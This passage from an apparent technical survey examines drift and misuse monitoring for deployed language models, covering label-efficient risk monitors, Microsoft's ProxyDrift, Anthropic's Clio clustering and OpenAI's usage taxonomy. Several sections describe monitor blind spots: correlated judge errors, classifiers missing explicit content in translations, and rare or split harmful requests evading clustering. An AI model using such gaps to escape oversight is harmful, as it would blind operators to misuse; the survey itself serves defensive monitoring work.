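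The average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. A monitor that used only the correct answers raised its alarm at around step 530, and the combined monitor raised its alarm at around step 500. The combined monitor therefore needed about 30 fewer human labels out of 530, a saving of 6%. The result also depended on the labelling model.

| Labelling model | Average alarm step, η fixed at 1 | Average alarm step, η adjusted |
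|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Even with GPT-4.1, a far stronger model than the one it was checking, the alarm came about 170 steps after the risk passed the limit. The false alarm rate stayed below its target throughout.

Part of the delay comes from tracking the average risk since monitoring began, which rises slowly after a long record of good performance. If a model has a 10% error rate for 200 days and then a 30% error rate, its average takes 67 days to pass 15%, even if the operator knows every correct answer. Zhang and colleagues accept this delay because they want to detect lasting deterioration. They contrast their method with others that test the current risk, including the one in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans,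 Verma and colleagues, 2025).

The savings would probably be smaller for the most capable models, because a company that monitors its best model usually has no better one to use as a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied methods that use human labels to correct a judge model's bias. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

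### Doing without human labels

Concept shift can leave prompts and scores unchanged, so any monitor without labels must assume some link between scores and errors. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* uses a stand-in for the loss, such as the model's own uncertainty. Its bound holds only if the stand-in's false warnings don't increase too much after the drift, relative to the errors it misses, and the operator can't check this condition without labels.

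Zhang and colleagues included this method in a test on photographs with increasing noise. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at around step 760, and the monitor that used only human labels raised one at around step 800. The label-free method raised none during the experiment. That method's caution avoids false alarms, but here it would have left the operator unaware of a real decline.

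### When the labelling model makes the same mistakes

Using another language model as the judge still requires an assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models judge one another's answers and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. When judge and model agreed on a wrong answer, the judge marked it as right. The overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own provider. Switching provider may not be enough, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two kinds of judge and in more expensive models from each provider.

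Drift makes this worse, because unfamiliar inputs can defeat both models at once. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong, and then a new kind of question grows to 20% of its traffic. It gets half of the new questions wrong, and the labelling model approves all of those answers. The true error rate is now

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18

but the labelling model reports 8%. A monitor based on its labels alone would show an improvement when errors had nearly doubled.

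The human sample corrects this. Among 100 randomly chosen answers, about 20 would be to new questions, and people would find about 10 errors that the labelling model had missed. That adds ten percentage points, bringing the estimate back to 18%. The shared mistakes therefore slow the monitor down, because all the evidence about the new questions comes from about 20 human labels, but they don't bias the estimate. The Qwen experiment probably included some shared mistakes, because the researchers had chosen the hard questions from the failures of a related model. In an image test with a deliberately inaccurate labelling model, the adjusted version performed about as well as human labels alone, while the version with η fixed at 1 could do worse.

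The correction works only if the human labels come from current traffic. If people had checked their 100 answers before the new questions arrived, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 8%. The same would happen if they could read only conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and the new questions came from users who had not. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that estimates can become biased when a judge's accuracy varies across inputs. Changing the monitored model can have a similar effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs became less reliable on another's.

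Using a safety classifier as the labelling model is no safer, because *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) points out that safety classifiers and monitors can also fail in situations outside their training data. Human graders can misjudge unfamiliar requests too, and the method treats the graders' labels as correct.

Both risk monitors also assume independent samples, an assumption Xie warns against for chatbot traffic. Drawing one prompt from each of many conversations would reduce this problem.

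Rare harms are a bigger obstacle. If harmful replies rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 replies will contain only one harmful reply on average, even after the increase. A labelling model cannot make up for a human sample with almost no examples of the problem. The method is much better suited to common errors, such as wrong answers to medical questions, than to the rare and severe failures that safety cases are often about.

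An operator could use the two approaches together by running a lightweight score monitor all the time and having people label more of the traffic when it raises an alarm. Some of the extra prompts they label would still have to be chosen at random. If people checked only the prompts with high scores, they would miss the harmful ones that the classifier had scored as safe.

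## Microsoft's ProxyDrift: choosing what to compare live traffic with

Zhang and colleagues' monitor needs people to check a sample of live inputs. Microsoft's engineers often can't read any, because privacy rules keep users' queries, the replies and the attached documents inside the company's production environment. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to track drift under those rules. The system, ProxyDrift, monitors an AI assistant that creates and edits documents in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. It measures how well the company's test queries match live traffic.

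### From conversations to counts

After each session, ProxyDrift describes the conversation along 21 dimensions. A language model inside the protected environment labels 17 of them, including the task (25 possible values), the subject area, the tone, the urgency and the kind of document requested. Ordinary software measures the other four, which are length in characters, length in words, language and attached file types. If someone urgently wants sales figures turned into slides, the labels might include "document creation", "business economics", "presentation" and "high urgency". When the model returns an invalid label, the software describes the error and lets it try again, up to ten times.

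Only the labels leave the protected environment, though even labels can reveal something about users. Daily jobs count the labels for each kind of task and how often each pair of labels occurs together. Microsoft compares these counts with the labels of its test queries.

ProxyDrift fills gaps in the tests by drawing new sets of labels and having a language model write a query for each. To avoid implausible requests, such as a legal document in a casual tone, the sampler links the dimensions in a tree and draws each label according to how often it occurs with the label before it, rather than independently. Once it has drawn "presentation", for example, it would usually draw "PowerPoint" as the file format. Microsoft generates new test data this way every week.

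Levit and colleagues tested whether the labels could be recovered from the queries. They took 450 sets of labels, had the model write three queries for each, and then labelled those queries again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the original and recovered labels was 0.28. It fell to 0.16 after they merged values that the model confused and rewrote unclear definitions. Because language models both wrote and labelled the queries, the experiment measures how well the two steps agree, and a person might still choose different labels. Rare values were also recovered less accurately than common ones. For example, curiosity and uncertainty were often relabelled as "neutral".

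### Measuring the mismatch

For each dimension, ProxyDrift compares the live shares *P* with the test shares *O* using the Jensen–Shannon distance. Like MAUVE, it keeps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences finite by comparing each list with a blend of the two, here their average, *M* = (*P* + *O*)/2:

JSD(*P*, *O*) = √[(KL(*P*‖*M*) + KL(*O*‖*M*)) / (2 ln 2)]

It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no category in common.

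Suppose 50% of live requests are for reports, 30% for presentations and 20% for spreadsheets, while the test set has 60%, 40% and 0%. The average of the two distributions is 55%, 35% and 10%. The live and test distributions diverge from that average by 0.045 and 0.106, so the distance between them is √(0.150/1.386), or about 0.33. A test set with 30%, 50% and 20% would also have 20% of its requests in the wrong categories, but its distance would be only 0.19. Levit and colleagues chose this measure because it penalises missing categories heavily.

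A distance of 0.33 is hard to interpret by itself, so ProxyDrift compares it with chance. It shuffles the test shares among the categories many times, averages the resulting distances and calculates

alignment = 1 − (actual distance / average shuffled distance)

with negative values set to zero. Three shares have six possible orders. Their distances in this example run from 0.33 to 0.58 and average 0.46, so the alignment is 0.28. That counts as "bad", the label for anything below one third, while "good" starts at two thirds.

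This correction fails when live traffic is evenly spread. If live requests split 50:50 and the tests split 51:49, swapping the test shares leaves the distance unchanged, so the alignment is 0 despite a nearly perfect match. If the live split is 90:10 and the test split is 91:9, the alignment is 0.96.

ProxyDrift then combines the dimensions into one score. A plain average would count some information twice, since a query with many words also has many characters. The system therefore processes the dimensions in order of importance and variety, and reduces the weight of each one that overlaps with earlier ones:

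share of weight kept by *i* = max(0, 1 − 0.8 × Σ MI(*i*, *j*) / *H*(*i*))

Here *H*(*i*) is the entropy of dimension *i*, which measures how unpredictable its labels are, and MI(*i*, *j*) is the mutual information, which measures how much of that unpredictability is removed by knowing an earlier dimension *j*. If the word count removes 90% of the uncertainty about the character count, the character count keeps 28% of its weight. With alignments of 0.3 for the task and 0.9 for each measure of length, and equal starting weights, the combined score would drop from 0.70 to 0.64. That lowers the test set's rating from "good" to "average", which is fair because the test set matches live traffic on little except length.

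### What the score of 0.9 measures

The published test used requests to create Excel files during the week of 2–8 April 2026. Levit and colleagues drew about 1,000 sets of labels with the tree-based sampler and about 1,000 with a simpler sampler that treats the dimensions as independent. They compared both samples, and an older test set that staff assembled by hand, with that week's traffic.

| Test set | Alignment |
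|---|---|
| Older, hand-made set | 0.284 |
| Independent sampler | 0.897 |
| Tree-based sampler | 0.917 |

The scores near 0.9 show that the samplers can reproduce the counts they draw from. They do not measure how quickly ProxyDrift detects a change or how often it raises false alarms, and the published evaluation reports neither. A score of 0.9 is close to the best that 1,000 draws can achieve. For a dimension with ten values, chance typically puts a sample of that size at a distance of about 0.04 from its source, which would give an alignment of 0.92 if the average shuffled distance were 0.5.

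Levit and colleagues credit the tree-based sampler's small lead to its more realistic combinations of labels. That explanation is unlikely, because the score compares one dimension at a time and does not measure how the test set combines them. Like separate KS tests, a monitor built on this score would miss a change in combinations.

Testing whole records can detect such changes. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) injected artificial changes into 137.5 million rows of data from the online retailer Trendyol. When the changes were strong, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy test flagged 80.4% of the changed stretches and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. It could not reliably detect changes that affected less than 0.6% of rows. ProxyDrift already stores counts for pairs of labels, so Microsoft could at least compare those counts.

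The low score of the older test set is the more useful result. Staff had built that set to exercise the product's functions, not to mirror traffic, and it made the assistant look better than it was. On a five-point scale, another language model rated the assistant's accuracy at 4.29 on the old queries and 3.71 on the new ones. The new queries are synthetic, and some of that gap could come from the way the model writes them. A language model given 100 human queries, 100 synthetic ones and a list of typical signs told them apart correctly 65% of the time. It recognised the human queries by typos, mixed languages and unstated context, which suggests that matching the labels does not fully reproduce how people write.

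### Five possible references

Live traffic is traditionally compared with training data. Google Cloud's *Model monitoring overview* calls a gap between the two "skew" and a change between two periods of live data "drift". Comparing with training data reveals inputs the model had little chance to learn from, and Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* recommends it for input drift. Both guides are about models that work on tables with fixed columns. A general language model learns from such a wide range of text that ordinary office requests would look unusual by comparison from the first day. The comparison also misses gaps in the safety assessment, since a model may have been trained on a lot of chemistry text without anyone testing how it handles dangerous chemistry questions.

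The safety test set is the most direct reference for whether the assessment covers current use. But safety testers deliberately include far more dangerous requests than users send, so a distance score between the test set and live traffic would be high at launch and stay high. It makes more sense to look for kinds of live input that the tests lack. Microsoft offers a simple measure of this, the out-of-bounds rate, which is the share of live values that never occur in the reference. In the spreadsheet example, it would be 20%. The rate doesn't measure how common each kind of input is, so a risky use that the tests include could grow from 1% to 30% of traffic without affecting it.

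An operator can also compare live traffic with traffic from the first weeks of deployment. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes a similar baseline for cases where the training data isn't available. The software calculates it from past traffic when the operator sets up the monitor and doesn't update it afterward. This comparison shows how far use has moved since launch, but it hides any mismatch that existed from the start. If the first customers were already using the product in untested ways, their traffic becomes the baseline. Early users may also be unusual, and a product launched in August would show a large shift when schools reopen.

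Comparing live traffic with last month's is convenient and reveals sudden changes, such as a new customer sending thousands of automated requests, but it is poor at detecting slow ones. Microsoft makes this comparison the default in Azure, although it advises that training data gives a more meaningful comparison.

Comparing live traffic with the written intended use can reveal a forbidden use even if it has been present every month since launch. If the written description excludes medical advice, any substantial share of medical requests calls for a closer look. But the description lists permitted uses without stating how common each should be, so this comparison misses changes in the mix. It also misses harmful requests that fit a broadly worded permitted use, such as a request for a phishing email when the permitted use is "writing documents".

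### How a rolling reference misses slow change

Google Cloud's *Monitor features* describes a tool that compares each snapshot of the data with the previous one. For categorical data, the tool measures the largest change in any category's share, with a default alarm threshold of 0.3.

Suppose medical questions make up 5% of a chatbot's traffic at launch and gain two percentage points every month. After two years they make up 53%, so the product's main use has changed. But each month differs from the previous one by only 0.02, far below the threshold, and this would remain true for as long as the growth continued at that pace. Daily comparisons would make each change even smaller.

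Against a fixed reference from launch, the gap would pass the operator's 0.3 threshold in month 16, or a 0.1 threshold in month 6. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) also describes a growing reference, which keeps the old data and adds the new. With equal traffic each month, the gap would grow about half as fast as against the fixed reference, because the added data would gradually move the reference toward current traffic.

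Lowering the threshold of the rolling comparison to 0.015 would catch this example, but ordinary monthly variation would probably trigger constant false alarms. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier works better. It would show a change of 0.24 here, and it accounts for school terms and holidays.

With a fixed reference, by contrast, a large but harmless change triggers an alarm every month until someone replaces the reference. An operator who replaces it just to stop the alarms has in effect adopted a rolling reference. Replacing it only after testing the system on the new mix would be safer, because the reference would then always represent traffic that an assessment has covered. The operator can run a rolling comparison alongside the fixed one to detect sudden changes sooner.

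### When live traffic is the reference

ProxyDrift reverses the usual arrangement by treating live traffic as the reference and checking whether the tests match it. The distance would be the same in either direction, but Microsoft responds to a low score by changing the tests, whereas hospital staff might respond to a drift alarm by retraining the model or switching it off.

This makes sense for measuring quality, since a company wants to know how well its product handles the requests it gets, but it creates a risk for safety. If Microsoft generates new test queries every week, the alignment should return to about 0.9 each time, however far traffic has moved since the last safety assessment. The high score means only that the tests are up to date, and someone still has to check whether the system passes them. Results also become harder to compare over time, because a lower pass rate could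 come from a worse model or from more difficult requests. Running an unchanged set of older tests alongside the new ones would separate these two causes.

The choice of period matters too. The week used in the Excel evaluation included Easter, when many offices close, so it may not represent an ordinary working week. Williams and colleagues first sampled from a long period because it covers more uses and evens out seasonal changes, but they now favour the most recent traffic.

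OpenAI's and Microsoft's methods have complementary weaknesses. OpenAI replayed real conversations, so its tests kept users' typos and odd phrasing but left out business customers and anyone who had not agreed to share data. ProxyDrift's tests lose the original wording, but its labelling step runs after each session, so the counts can include customers whose text engineers are not allowed to read.

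### Uses without a category and rare hazards

ProxyDrift can count only what its list of labels describes, so a new use ends up in the nearest category or under "other". Engineers might notice that "other" is growing, but they cannot read the conversations to find out why. Systems that group conversations without a fixed list are better suited to finding new uses.

The paper's second case shows why the choice of labels matters. Levit and colleagues studied questions about Excel files by adding four yes-or-no labels that the general list lacked, such as whether the answer depended on a formula or a filter. Users disliked the answers to all four kinds of question more often than average, though the clearest difference was only 1.77 standard errors. The engineers then found that the software had been dropping formulas and filter settings to save space before passing files to the model. After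 they fixed this, the model gave satisfactory answers in three of five sampled complaints about formulas and two of five about filters. The samples are tiny, but the fault was real, and the original 21 dimensions had no label for it.

None of those dimensions records whether a request is dangerous. A spreadsheet for planning a school chemistry lesson and one for planning a chemical attack could receive identical labels. The importance weights have a similar bias, because experts set them according to what matters for answer quality.

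Even if a label for dangerous requests were added, a test set containing none could score almost perfectly on it. Suppose one live request in 10,000 is dangerous. The Jensen–Shannon distance for that label is then 0.007 and the average shuffled distance is 0.50, so the alignment is 0.99. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would receive 10,000 dangerous ones. An operator should monitor the number of such requests directly and leave it out of the average.

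Matching the tests to live traffic does not solve this either, because a perfectly matched set of 1,000 queries would usually contain no dangerous requests. Targeted attacks provide evidence much faster than ordinary prompts. Kaur calculates that if an attack would succeed 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% on a safe one, a single failed attempt provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

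OpenAI keeps targeted tests alongside its replayed conversations for this reason. Williams and colleagues also suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for their true share of traffic. If a model failed on 20 of 500 dangerous test requests, and one in 10,000 live requests was dangerous, those requests would cause about four failures per million live requests. That calculation requires an up-to-date count of dangerous requests, which a system like ProxyDrift could supply if its classifier had a label for them and recognised them reliably.

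## Anthropic's Clio: clustering conversations to find unforeseen uses

Usage clustering groups conversations by similarity, without preset categories, so it can pick out new uses that a fixed list of labels like ProxyDrift's would force into an old category. The best-documented example is Clio, which Anthropic runs on conversations with its Claude models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) presents the system as a way to find "unknown unknowns", meaning uses and risks that nobody thought to test for before release.

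### One conversation, step by step

Suppose someone tells Claude they have picked mushrooms near Keswick, with white gills and a ring on the stem, and asks whether they can eat them. Claude asks about the base of the stem and then advises against eating them.

Clio first extracts attributes of the conversation, such as its length, language and topic. Ordinary software counts the messages, while a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, describes the request in at most two sentences and leaves out identifying details. For this conversation, it might write that the user wanted to know whether a wild mushroom was safe to eat.

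Clio then converts this summary to an embedding of 768 numbers. The grouping depends on what Haiku was asked to summarise. If it had described the user's style of prompting instead of the request, the mushroom conversation would have been grouped with quite different conversations.

Next, the k-means algorithm sorts the summaries into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the centres settle. Each round reduces the total squared distance

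Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − μ(*i*)‖²

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of summary *i* and μ(*i*) is the centre of its cluster. The mushroom question would probably join questions about berries and garden plants. Tamkin and colleagues don't claim that such clusters have natural borders. They describe the types of conversation as a continuous space, which k-means divides into neighbourhoods.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels each cluster using 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest from outside, so that the label captures what sets the cluster apart. A label might be "Identify wild plants and mushrooms".

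A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds their labels and descriptions, groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to the best-fitting one, and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until only a few top-level categories remain. The mushroom cluster might end up under "Answer questions about nature", which might in turn be under "Give everyday practical advice". Staff browse the result as a map or a tree and can colour it by language, growth rate or other attributes.

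Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, assuming 1,000 tokens per conversation. Summaries account for $45 of that. Reading 100,000 agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each would cost $2,500 at the same prices.

### What the synthetic test leaves open

To validate Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 categories. Clio summarised and clustered them, then sorted its clusters into the categories. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

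However, Clio received the 20 correct categories for the last step, so the score doesn't show that it could have discovered them. When it created its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The test was also easier because each category contained about 970 conversations, while a new use may start with a handful among a million. And because Claude wrote the conversations, they were probably tidier than real ones.

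On a second set of 19,488 conversations about dangerous or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%, which is the more relevant figure for safety monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which may have affected both the writing and the sorting.

In checks on real conversations, staff judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. They found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, and the mismatch was often subtle. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some topics, though they tended to keep the most harmful one. None of these tests measured how soon Clio detects a change in traffic or how often its results suggest a change that hasn't happened.

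### A product launch and an election

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. The company had tested it for risks but did not expect to have thought of them all, so staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules, but they don't name any particular harm Clio uncovered.

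*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the same launch in more detail, using data from a companion tool. The tool summarises each interaction and then typically summarises all the summaries for one user. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or someone defrauding advertisers, and only the pattern across many requests shows which. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst behaviour they saw was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The tool also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Its list of harms did not explicitly cover these, but its instructions were to flag anything overtly harmful.

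In the months before the November 2024 US elections, Anthropic staff had Claude pick out conversations even loosely related to US politics, then ran Clio on them. Most clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff investigated others with further Clio runs, read some individual conversations and removed accounts. Most of the activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

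Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that elections accounted for less than 0.5% of use, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US vote. In about two-thirds of these conversations, users asked for explanation or analysis. Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including warnings, but does not say how many of them Clio prompted. Clio arrived after India, Mexico and Britain had voted, and Lawfare described its arrival as "better late than never".

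These two cases are weaker evidence of discovery than the phrase "unknown unknowns" suggests, because campaigning was already against the rules and the election date was public. Clio evidently helped staff find familiar kinds of misuse. It may have found unfamiliar ones too, but Anthropic describes its findings only in general terms.

### Accounts that looked harmless one at a time

In late September 2024, Clio grouped together a large number of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic and from many different accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found an automated network generating spam to manipulate search results, and removed it. In another case, many accounts had used the same complex prompt structure to obtain sexually explicit role-play. In a third, unusual traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling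 access to Claude.

An OOD detector would probably have missed the keyword network, because a request for keywords is ordinary. Software that searches for repeated text would also have missed some of the activity, because several of the groups varied their wording. Clio grouped the requests by meaning, which showed how many there were.

The safety team runs Clio with fewer privacy protections than other staff do. Ordinary runs delete clusters with too few accounts or conversations. This is one of several privacy layers that the attacks in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) are meant to defeat. Safety runs keep these clusters, and a few authorised employees can trace them to accounts. Keeping small clusters helps detect drift because a new use starts small, and an ordinary run would hide it until its cluster reached the minimum size.

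Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster. If 3% of the conversations in a cluster of 1,000 did not clearly belong there, that would be about 30 conversations, some of them possibly from innocent users.

### Comparing two scores for each cluster

Anthropic also runs safety classifiers on its traffic, and Clio can help staff find the classifiers' mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in the autumn of 2024 and had Claude rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. For every cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which means that each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other, so the two can still differ substantially for a given cluster.

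The disagreements revealed classifier errors in both directions. The classifiers flagged too many people who wanted help with their own CVs, probably because the personal details made these requests look like attempts to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. But they often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence, and only 31% of one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may still have refused the requests that the classifiers missed.

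Leong's monitor relies on the classifier's own scores, so it would have had trouble finding the translation problem. Clio clusters the translations by topic, regardless of how the classifier scored them.

This check relies on Claude's ratings being accurate. They had a rank correlation of 0.84 with staff ratings on 200 conversations, but Anthropic's automated safety tools had already flagged half of those, and the rest were a random sample. The test therefore probably included very few harmful conversations that the tools had missed, which are the ones that matter here. Averaging can also hide a serious problem. If five conversations in a cluster of 1,000 were rated 5 and the others 1, the average would be 1.02.

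### What forms no cluster

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for detecting rare behaviour, however serious. A single person planning a poisoning would go unnoticed in a cluster about mushrooms or household chemicals. Sampling makes rare uses even harder to detect. If clusters average 100 conversations, as in the cost estimate, and staff sample 1% of traffic, a new use would need about 10,000 conversations to fill one. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they would help attackers work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

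Clio also can't determine intent. A question about mushroom poisoning symptoms could come from a worried parent or a poisoner, and someone with a harmful plan can split it across several requests or several companies' models.

For these reasons, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. In a safety case, the lack of a cluster for a particular use would be evidence only that the use was not common in the sampled traffic. Even safety runs leave out some customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

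Clio could also miss a trend that consists mainly of a new name, such as that of a drug, because its instructions tell Haiku to leave proper nouns out of the summaries it writes before clustering. Haiku doesn't always follow this instruction, as some published summaries mention *Minecraft*. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related weakness in embeddings, which poorly represent topics that emerged after the embedding model was trained.

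Cohen and colleagues' system, built at Google, has a language model extract keywords from each conversation, propose topics based on the most common ones, and sort the conversations into those topics. Its topic descriptions matched the contents better than those of *Urania* (2025), an earlier tool that clusters embeddings under formal privacy guarantees. It also cost more, at about $175 compared with $40 for a million short requests. But the experiments used fixed collections, such as film reviews and news from 1987, so they don't show that the system finds new topics sooner. Cohen and colleagues say that telling new trends from noise remains an open challenge.

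### When a new cluster is not a new use

K-means always returns *k* clusters, and their borders depend on the whole sample. Suppose *k* is 2 and the summaries lie along a line, with 100 plant questions at 0, 100 mushroom questions at 4 and 100 recipes at 9. Grouping the mushrooms with the plants gives a total squared distance from the cluster centers of 800, and grouping them with the recipes gives 1,250, so the best solution groups them with the plants.

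In spring, plant questions rise to 400 and nothing else changes. The totals are now 1,280 and 1,250, so the mushroom questions are grouped with the recipes. Staff would see a new cluster, perhaps labelled "Cook wild mushrooms", even though the mushroom questions had not changed.

New clusters can have other spurious causes:

- K-means usually starts from random centres, so it can divide the same data differently on each run.
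- Anthropic adjusts *k* to the size of the dataset, so a larger sample may split an old use into several clusters.
- Claude's labels vary from run to run, so an old cluster can return under a new name.
- Anthropic has used two sampling methods, one of which gives more weight to long conversations. A switch between them would make some uses appear to grow.

### Matching clusters across weeks

The simplest way to keep weeks comparable is to save last week's cluster centres and assign this week's conversations to them, but this hides the new uses that clustering was supposed to reveal, because each one joins the nearest old cluster. To find new uses, staff have to cluster again and match the new clusters with the old ones.

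Researchers in network security have a method for this. Huang, Gioacchini and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Cluster Analysis to Detect and Track Novelty in Network Telescopes*, studied computers that sent unsolicited traffic to a block of unused internet addresses. Each day they clustered about 8,000 active senders. To compare an old cluster *X* with a new cluster *Y*, they calculated

match = (members of *X* now in *Y*) / (members of *X* still active)

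If 60 of a cluster's 100 senders were still active the next day and 45 of them fell into one new cluster, the match score would be 45/60, or 0.75. A score of 0.65 or more counted as a strong match and usually meant that the old cluster had survived. If the best score was between 0.3 and 0.65, the old cluster had split. If several old clusters strongly matched the same new one, the new cluster had absorbed the minor ones. If a new cluster had no adequate match the day before, the researchers searched all earlier days and called it a novelty only if they found no match there either. This left them 10 to 20 of each day's 50 to 70 clusters to examine as new.

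The method works because the same computers appear week after week, but two weekly samples of conversations have no members in common. Staff can still compare the weeks, because k-means centres can classify any conversation, old or new. Suppose this week's run produces a cluster of 200 conversations, and staff assign last week's equally large sample to this week's centres. If 190 of last week's conversations fall into the same cluster, the use is old and only the cluster's boundary has moved. If only five do, the use has grown fortyfold and someone should investigate. Staff must use the same summarising and embedding models for both weeks, so after an update they would have to reprocess the old conversations, which is possible only if those have been kept.

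*LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) describes a system that instead maintains one set of clusters over time. When two clusters have a cosine similarity above 0.92, where 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction, a language model decides whether to merge them. Small clusters with no new cases for 30 days become candidates for removal, but the system archives them instead of deleting them. Without an archive, seasonal uses would look new every year. *Summarization and Matching of Density-Based Clusters in Streaming Environments* (2011) describes how analysts can search such an archive for earlier clusters that resemble a new one.

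### Clio and similar tools in 2025 and 2026

For its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, whereas earlier reports in the series used seven-day samples. It found that tax-related clusters were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The share of personal conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A monitor should therefore compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays, because comparing it with the day before would show a large shift every week.

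Some changes were slower. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up a smaller share of use in February 2026 than in November 2025. As use spreads across more tasks, more of it may fall into clusters too small for an ordinary Clio run to display.

Clio also helped with investigations into misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients. The operation used Claude to write posts and to decide which real users' posts each account should like, share or comment on. Anthropic banned the operator. It credits Clio alongside its classifiers and a tool that summarises each user's activity, so Clio's own contribution is unclear.

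Other researchers at Anthropic used Clio in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) to sort conversations into a fixed list of work tasks. They repeated the analysis with Clio's own clusters and got similar results for broad questions, such as which groups of occupations use Claude most.

Clusters can also supply material for tests before release. According to *Clio*, an entry in an online guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, clusters of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's task preferences, which was part of its welfare assessment. A safety team could use the same method to write test prompts for a newly discovered use.

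## OpenAI's ChatGPT usage study: counting against a fixed list of uses

Clusters are hard to compare from one week to the next because their boundaries change. A usage taxonomy avoids this problem by having a classifier sort conversations into a fixed list of categories. The largest published example is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al.), a September 2025 working paper by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard. The paper studies ChatGPT's economic value rather than its safety, but an operator could use the same method to check whether its traffic still resembles the uses it tested.

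### Four labels for one message

Chatterji and colleagues sorted about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts, held between May 2024 and June 2025. They had GPT-5 label one user message at a time, with up to ten earlier messages as context. They chose single messages because some people use one long conversation for many subjects.

OpenAI has published the prompts. One of its examples is "rewrite this HR complaint", for which the classifiers have to answer four questions:

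- **Is it work?** OpenAI's own answer for this example is yes.
- **What does the user want?** The choices are asking (for information or advice), doing (having the model produce something) and expressing (neither). This is doing.
- **What is the topic?** There are 24 choices, including "other" and "unclear". This one fits "edit or critique provided text", which OpenAI counts under Writing, one of seven broader groups.
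- **Which work activity is it?** The list has 332 activities from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The closest is probably "Edit written materials or documents".

A further classifier judged the quality of the interaction.

### How well the labels match human judgment

According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the researchers did not read users' messages, so nobody checked these labels against the messages themselves. Instead, the researchers tested the classifiers on public WildChat conversations that people had also labelled.

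Researchers usually report agreement as κ (kappa), which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

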